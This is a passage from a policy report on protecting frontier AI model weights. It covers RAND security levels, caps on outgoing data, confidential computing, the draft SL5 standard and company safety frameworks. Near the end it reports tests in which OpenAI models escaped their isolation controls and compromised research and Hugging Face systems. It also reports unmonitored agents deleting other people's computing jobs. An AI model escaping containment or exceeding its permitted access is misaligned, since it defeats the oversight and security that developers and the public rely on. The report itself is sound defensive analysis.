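Developers should also recalculate RAND's example limits before adopting them, because the examples aren't fully consistent. For SL3, RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month per researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave each year, which is 30 percent of a two-terabyte model instead of the suggested 1 percent. SL5 allows 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, which is also 600 gigabytes a year and six times the SL4 limit for this model. The SL5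 rule isn't necessarily weaker, since several people have to approve each transfer, but a fixed limit in gigabytes protects a small model much less than a large one.

### The dispute over limits

The experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some told RAND that the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work. Others said they wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate users.

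Both views are plausible because they suit different uses of a model. A researcher who mainly reads text would hardly notice a quota of one gigabyte a month, which is enough for more than 300,000 pages. For a popular public service, the compression study assumes 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That comes to three terabytes a day, more than the whole two-terabyte model.

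A total limit high enough for such a service can't guarantee that the weights won't be stolen. A thief would still have to hide the stolen data among ordinary answers, so the developer would depend on checking what the traffic contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) develops such checks. It points out that defenders benefit because weights are large and a model's normal output is predictable, while attackers benefit from the enormous number of requests that users expect to make. The checks do not cover side channels, theft through a developer's laptop or physical removal of the storage device.

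Developers can also reduce the amount of legitimate data, which allows a stricter limit. Text compresses much better than weights, so a server can shrink its answers before sending them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a more radical design, in which the most capable model gives only very short answers to a weaker model's questions, and the weaker model writes the full text for the user.

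Pictures, sound and video need far more bandwidth than text. By the compression study's estimates, adding one picture a day to a user's ten pages of text multiplies the data sent by about 50. If separate servers produce the pictures and sound, the connection to the language model's weights can stay low-bandwidth.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also tests three changes to the weights. Making them harder to compress increased the resources needed for compression by only 3 to 10 percent. Changing them regularly, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, looked promising until the researchers found a way to reverse much of the effect. The third method adds a hidden mark that records where and when a copy was in use. It takes few resources and survived ordinary retraining, but the researchers did not test it against attempts to remove it. Such a mark may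 help investigators trace a leak, but it doesn't let them retrieve the file.

### Confidential computing

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which shields weights inside protected hardware while a machine uses them, was an important next step. In 2024, however, RAND considered the technology too immature for commercial use on AI chips. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth, among the priorities that Gekker and colleagues put to experts in 2026.

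The technology has since become much more practical. *OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building commercial services on the confidential computing features of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the same machine with and without the protection. When running models with the protection on, a well-configured system handled only 1 to 3 percent less work, while one with standard settings handled 30 to 40 percent less. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but a broader survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), also reports a slowdown of less than 7 percent for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

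Speed is therefore no longer a strong argument against confidential computing. Physical security is a bigger problem. RAND requires hardware that resists physical attack, but according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, manufacturers have moved towards faster designs that give up some of this resistance. Data centre owners who use confidential computing still need guards and locks to keep attackers away from the machines.

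Chips that support confidential computing must also be set up specifically to protect weights. Many services use confidential computing to hide customers' questions from the company that runs the machines. RAND adds that protecting weights requires keeping the decryption key inside the protected hardware and running only audited code there, with nothing released except the model's answers. If the approved code has a function for exporting the weights, the hardware won't block the export.

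Thiergart and colleagues also point out that current chips can check whether each operation has approval, but can't prevent someone from combining approved operations in a way that leaks data. They suggest having the chip check the order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code that developers have verified as a whole. Chip makers have to include some of these features before they finalise a design, so AI developers need to ask for them years in advance.

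### How much security is enough?

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3 and whether the whole level should be slightly stricter or more lenient. They disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some believed that SL3 was enough to stop every attacker, while others told RAND that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The first view is hard to reconcile with what states have done. The Stuxnet attackers reached an isolated Iranian nuclear plant through its suppliers, and SL3 doesn't even require isolation. An AI developer may be a lower priority for its enemies than a nuclear programme, which would make an OC5 attack less likely, but SL3 would be no better at stopping one.

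The claim that nothing can stop OC5 is harder to test, because successful operations at that level may never become public. Even if the claim is true, strong defences could force a state to spend more, wait longer or use methods that are more likely to be discovered. They would also stop many OC4 operations. The experts' disagreement is therefore a better reason not to promise complete protection than not to pay for SL4.

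Experts also disagreed about the burden of security measures, especially those that would make it harder for researchers to work together. Some told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Many existing tools for debugging models or studying how they work need full access to the weights, so even at SL3 developers would have to rewrite the tools or do this work on isolated computers.

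In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argues that AI developers can't simply copy the methods of government agencies. Security clearances take too long for the AI industry, many of its technical staff aren't US citizens, and engineers don't want to move to a remote data centre. Dividing information as strictly as government programmes do would also slow research too much. Thiergart recommends making the systems much simpler, since every extra component gives attackers another possible way in. Simplification also takes time, but it could make a system easier to maintain as well as to defend.

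Cost is another obstacle. Nevo, who led the 2024 study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would require tens of billions of dollars. Nevo also writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. A company has limited reason to build such a facility alone, because it would bear only part of the harm from a theft and might fall behind rivals that spent less on security.

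Nevo proposes developing the tools and buildings now and deciding later whether to use them. The US government would first pay for small facilities that run models but don't train them from scratch. This would be a cheaper way to test the design, and could give a developer somewhere to move a model that turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force has begun to turn this approach into detailed requirements. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026, with 43 security controls. They focused on measures that take years to prepare, so a developer that implemented all 43 would still need many ordinary controls to reach SL5.

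The draft describes a network with no outside connections. The network contains more strictly protected areas, called weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and the machines that need direct access to them. Only tested and digitally signed code may run in an enclave. Researchers can experiment more freely elsewhere on the network, but can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave.

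Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, and staff must carry anything larger out on encrypted storage devices. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one physical delivery a day, but describe this as speculative.

Other controls cover buildings, staff and suppliers:

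- Metal shielding has to block radio signals from the machines in weight enclaves.
- At least two authorised people have to be present in the most sensitive areas at all times.
- Connections between sites have to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.
- Employees fall into five groups according to their access, with stricter vetting and monitoring for each higher group.

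The draft avoids much of the conflict between security and customer service because it covers training and internal use. It is mainly concerned with companies close to automating their own AI research, which would get more value from using their best model privately than from selling access to it. A developer that depends on selling that access would find the same isolation much harder to accept. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart left open whether developers could run models at all under SL5.

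The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That timetable may be too slow. According to the draft, OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, writes on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 if developers continue on their present path.

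Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help, or whether any encrypted connection between distant sites can withstand an OC5 attacker. They also haven't set a number for the limit on outgoing data. The draft lets a company's security chief approve its buildings, and the task force is unsure how much assurance this provides.

### Fixed levels or flexible frameworks

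Not all security specialists favour fixed levels. NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework, for example, largely leaves each organisation to define its own requirements. This is sensible when organisations have very different systems, as hospitals and banks do, and mostly bear their own losses.

AI developers have more in common with one another than organisations in general do, and a theft from one developer could harm many people outside the company. Under a flexible framework, one developer could prepare for criminals and another for foreign states, and both could truthfully claim to follow it. RAND therefore names the attackers each security level should stop and gives concrete examples of the necessary measures. This makes it easier for outsiders to recognise a plan that falls far short.

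A company may also meet every fixed requirement and still overlook a weakness that the requirements don't cover, and numbers such as 50 gigabytes a month become outdated as models change. RAND describes its levels as benchmarks, not a complete standard, and allows developers to reach the same goal by other means. Outsiders then have to test whether the alternative works, which is harder than checking a list.

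The SL5 draft combines the two approaches. It builds on a large NIST catalogue of controls, many of which contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation choose which. Thiergart and colleagues specify that these actions should include operations involving the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. For AI developers, the combination is probably better than either approach alone, because it sets a common minimum where a mistake could harm the public and leaves engineers free to choose the details. It works only if someone fills in the important blanks, and one of these, the limit on data leaving a weight enclave, is still empty.

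## How companies and regulators use the tiers, and where developers stand

The leading AI developers set out their security commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the dangers of their most capable models. In these frameworks, a company usually commits to protecting a model from certain attackers once the model can do something dangerous. Companies can specify those attackers using RAND's ready-made security levels, but they use the levels in different ways, and some hardly use them at all.

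### From a dangerous ability to a promise

Anthropic first applied its current standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The standard is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. States with weapons programmes need this help much less than small groups do, so Anthropic concentrated on keeping the weights away from small groups.

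In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to check that its model weights were highly protected against non-state attackers. The commitment covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded any state that targets Anthropic specifically with new methods, and about ten non-state groups with similar resources.

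The same version narrowed the promise about insiders to "basic" insider risk, which comes from people without access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives the reasons in its list of changes. ASL-3 addresses the danger of large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which Anthropic thinks is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The policy adds that only a small number of employees might be able to steal a model.

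This argument doesn't account for a single insider publishing the weights, which would give everyone an unguarded model. Meta's LLaMA spread in roughly this way in 2023. The exclusion also means that a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3, because RAND's OC3 tier includes senior researchers who work with the weights.

### Three frameworks compared

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels most directly. Its September 2025 version assigns a minimum level to each dangerous ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models as "High" or "Critical" and sets a standard of protection for each rating.

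| Company | Ability that triggers protection | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Serious help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks | About SL2 |
| | Substantial acceleration of AI research | About SL3 |
| | Full automation of AI research | About SL4 |
| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Controls that meet a "High" standard |
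| | "Critical" ability in the same fields | A stricter standard, with development halted until OpenAI has specified it |
| Anthropic | Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 |
| | Help with new types of weapon | At least ASL-3 |
| | Automation of AI research | A programme of security projects |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to check against a threat model, but its lowest level, SL2, is not very demanding. SL2 is meant to stop a lone professional hacker, not a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee. The minimum that Google DeepMind sets for a model that could help a terrorist group make a weapon therefore doesn't cover a group that bribes an engineer. The company may well protect its models better than the minimum.

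OpenAI's "High" standard describes kinds of control, such as access management, layered defences and independent audits, without naming a tier of attacker they must stop. This leaves OpenAI free to improve its methods, but an outsider can't tell from the framework whether the company expects to withstand OC3 or OC4.

### A recommendation that Anthropic does not promise to follow

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, it recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of these models.

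The policy also recommends roughly SL4 for models that automate AI research. These models should be secure even against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. For example, if models normally became nine times better in a year, doubling the pace would make them 81 times better (9 × 9) in the same period.

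Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company now argues that a pause by one careful developer would let less careful ones set the pace. In explaining the change, Anthropic also cited RAND's view that protection against the strongest states isn't currently possible without government help.

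Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong safety case. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are weaker. These conditions are hard to meet, because companies rarely know how well their rivals protect their secrets. In practice, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to reach SL4 by a particular date.

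Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, contains the company's nearest dated goals. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, but it doesn't publish the full list. It built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, mostly to find out how much the security would reduce productivity. It put less effort into the physical protection that a real version would need. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

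According to the roadmap, AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, months before the July target. Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its goals by then, but it doesn't claim that together they amount to SL4.

### What European and Californian rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the machines they run on. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains what this involves. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

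Each signatory must write down a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and future capabilities. The company must then choose measures that meet the goal. An appendix lists the expected measures, including a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, hardened interfaces, background checks, and, where appropriate, outside security reviews. A company can use other measures if they achieve the same result.

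These requirements closely resemble SL3, and the third draft of the Code named SL3 as the minimum. The final text doesn't mention RAND's levels, but the attackers it lists are essentially those in OC3. A company also has to prepare for attacks by states only if it "expects" them. A developer that has publicly described foreign spies as a threat would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect them.

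The Code is stricter than ASL-3 on insiders because it doesn't exempt employees who work with the weights. Anthropic may still comply with the Code, since it says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its own policy.

The Code's security commitment, unlike the rest of the Code, doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from stealing the less capable model. As open models improve, the security commitment comes to cover only newer models. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template framework based on the Code, with sections on security measures, outside assessors, and when a company's models are likely to reach higher tiers of risk.

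California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff, but it doesn't specify how strong the protection must be.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Companies at that level should be able to keep out criminal syndicates but not a determined intelligence agency.

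Later accounts differ slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also places the companies "at or just below" SL3, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below a "required" Level 3. RAND's levels aren't a legal requirement, and the original wording leaves open whether either company has reached SL3.

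Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", far below what they would need to defend against China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security didn't match their warnings about the dangers of AI. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require them to.

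Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been described and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

Even so, by Faisal's account, Anthropic had conceded in its August risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or better. It placed sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who use new chains of zero-days. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers, and that it was investing heavily in becoming able to do so.

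The same report revealed an internal model, "Model 2", which Anthropic described as somewhat more capable than its best released model at the time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, thezvi points out that this model still had only ASL-3 protection. Banerjee considered this kind of target, a private model that helps with AI research, the most valuable to a lagging state. If that is right, ASL-3 does not cover the attackers with the most to gain from stealing Model 2.

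In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had made errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It didn't consider them a significant risk for that model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

There is much more public evidence about Anthropic than about OpenAI, mostly because Anthropic publishes more about its own failures. This doesn't show that Anthropic is less secure, and the newspaper's sources gave both companies the same rating.

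### What an outside review can establish

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, but it casts more doubt on a finding that a company has reached a security level than on a finding that it hasn't. A level covers every route to the weights, so a reviewer can show that a company falls short by finding one serious gap, but has to check every route to confirm that it has reached the level. Without access to internal systems, RAND could probably show that a company lacked something SL3 requires, but not that it met all the requirements.

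A company's own documents can reveal such gaps. Anthropic doesn't promise in its policy to stop insiders who can reach the weights, so its promise is narrower than SL3. The company may have taken precautions against those insiders anyway.

A reviewer with full access could use records to check many SL3 requirements, such as how many people can copy the weights, how quickly staff devices receive updates, and how much data leaves the weight store. But records can be incomplete. thezvi describes an incident from the August report in which an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored started agents, also unmonitored, on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed only because the agents accidentally deleted other people's computing jobs.

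Reviewers therefore also need to attack the system, but even a long series of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it seems. If testers carried out 20 independent operations with the full resources of OC3 and all of them failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it was below 1 percent would take about 300 failures in a row, which would cost up to $300 million at OC3's limit of $1 million per operation.

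AI agents make software tests far cheaper, but repeated runs by one model on one network aren't independent of each other. An agent also can't test whether an engineer would take a bribe.

Nobody outside a few governments could carry out a realistic test of SL4 or SL5. A private company can't legally threaten employees' families, intercept equipment in the post or tap telephone cables to test defences. Reviewers therefore have to rely more on the system's design and on what intelligence agencies will share about their own methods.

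Reviews of other risks show what better access could look like. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company with even deeper access.

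Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report leaves out important information and covers a model that automates AI research. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their own conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at other times but didn't for the August report.

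A similar review of security would have to keep more details secret, since a published list of weaknesses would help attackers. The reviewers could instead publish the security level the company reached, the tests they ran, and whether anyone stopped them from testing something.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of December 2025, no intruder had been publicly documented stealing the weights of a leading closed model, and the incidents that became public over the following year didn't change this. The best-known leaks, from Meta and Mistral, came through people authorized to hold the files. Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's business systems but not its weights.

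The most serious known case of unauthorised use in 2026 involved contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few people at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous questions about biology. They didn't take any weights. Anthropic learned about the problem from an outside tip after the route had been open for several weeks, and then stopped them within 90 minutes.

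AI models have also broken into their own developer's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes tests in which the company's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI doesn't describe this as a theft of weights, but it shows that security around frontier research can fail without a human attacker.

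The lack of confirmed thefts is some evidence that criminals haven't stolen a model, since they might sell it, publish it or demand a ransom, any of which could expose the theft. It is much weaker evidence about states, because a spy agency has good reason to use a stolen model secretly, and some state-backed intrusions have stayed hidden for years. A developer that discovered a theft might also keep it secret to protect an investigation or its share price.

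A lack of public reports can be weak evidence that no theft has happened. Suppose, as an invented example, that there was a 20 percent chance that a state had stolen a frontier model, and a 25 percent chance that the public would have heard by now if one had. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only from 20 percent to 16 percent. If nine out of ten thefts became public, hearing nothing would lower it to about 2 percent.

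A theft would not necessarily be obvious from a rival's releases. If a foreign company's model suddenly behaved much like Claude, distillation could explain the resemblance as well as theft could. The public record therefore supports only the claim that nobody has confirmed a theft.

### How other industries enforce security

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looks at how the United States makes companies in other high-risk industries protect themselves. It compares seven sets of rules, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies, and draws on interviews with experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. For each set of rules, a government agency or industry body had concluded that market forces alone would not produce enough security.

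They found four elements that a working regime needs:

- an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it;
- clear security requirements;
- a way to check compliance, such as audits;
- penalties for companies that fail, or benefits that they can lose.

Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. Mitch and colleagues also recommend matching the requirements to each company's risk and resources, and involving the industry in writing them, so that companies see the rules as legitimate.

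Under its voluntary framework, Anthropic writes its own requirements, chooses its reviewers with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and can change the policy whenever it likes. Its risk reports make it easier to notice when it falls short, but nobody can fine it for missing a goal on its roadmap. The EU has requirements, a regulator and penalties, but checking compliance is harder because the Commission needs enough specialists to judge whether a company's measures meet its security goal.

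Mitch and colleagues describe four options for the United States:

| Approach | Who would run it | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Approval for government use | The agency that manages federal purchasing | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
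| Self-regulation with government help | The companies themselves | Low | Low | Low |

Only the mandatory standards aim to protect against states. The institute would inspect companies, have government hackers test their systems, protect whistleblowers, and suspend the operations of companies that failed to comply. The voluntary options cost less and could draw on the industry's expertise, but they have to stay lenient enough for companies to join. A developer could also avoid the government-approval scheme by not selling to the government.

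The ratings are the researchers' judgements about regimes that don't exist yet, so the real results could differ. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend a single option. They say the choice depends on how dangerous AI is likely to be, and that strict rules make more sense if it could cause a catastrophe.

### Who should pay for protection against states?

The companies accept that there should be some rules, though that is easier than accepting a particular security level with a deadline. OpenAI wants governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, but it also wants security duties for the services that host models and the businesses and people that use them. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the law should make developers test their models for four kinds of risk and publish a risk report at least every six months. It said that transparency alone would not be enough.

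There is a good case for making companies pay to protect model weights, because they create the weights, profit from them and decide how quickly to build more dangerous models. If taxpayers covered the cost, a developer would have less reason to consider it before training a model that needs protection from state attackers. Neuberger's criticism also implies that the companies can already afford to do more.

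The argument for public money is that companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and that defending against foreign intelligence services is normally a government's job. SL5 data centres could also cost tens of billions of dollars, by Nevo's estimate. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) also says better security could cost the companies heavily. According to Mehta, experts responded to the December reviews by calling for more government oversight and more investment.

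To meet SL4 and SL5, a company can hire guards and build shielded rooms, but it also needs secret intelligence about who plans to attack it and government security checks for its staff, neither of which it can provide for itself. Mitch and colleagues suggest the government could share intelligence with AI developers and open its testing and vetting programmes to them, even without new rules.

The case for a legal requirement is strongest at SL3. RAND designed that level so that a company could achieve it, it mainly protects against criminals and insiders, and the EU's Code already sets a similar standard. A developer that can't reach SL3 has little excuse for building models that it thinks would be dangerous if terrorists obtained them.

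SL4 is harder to impose on one company or country alone. A strict rule in the United States would slow American developers while their foreign rivals carried on, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for not committing to SL4. But the same competition makes theft more likely, because a rival that falls behind gains more from stealing a model. If the leading developer saves a year by postponing SL4 and a competitor then steals its model, the developer loses much of the lead it was trying to protect.
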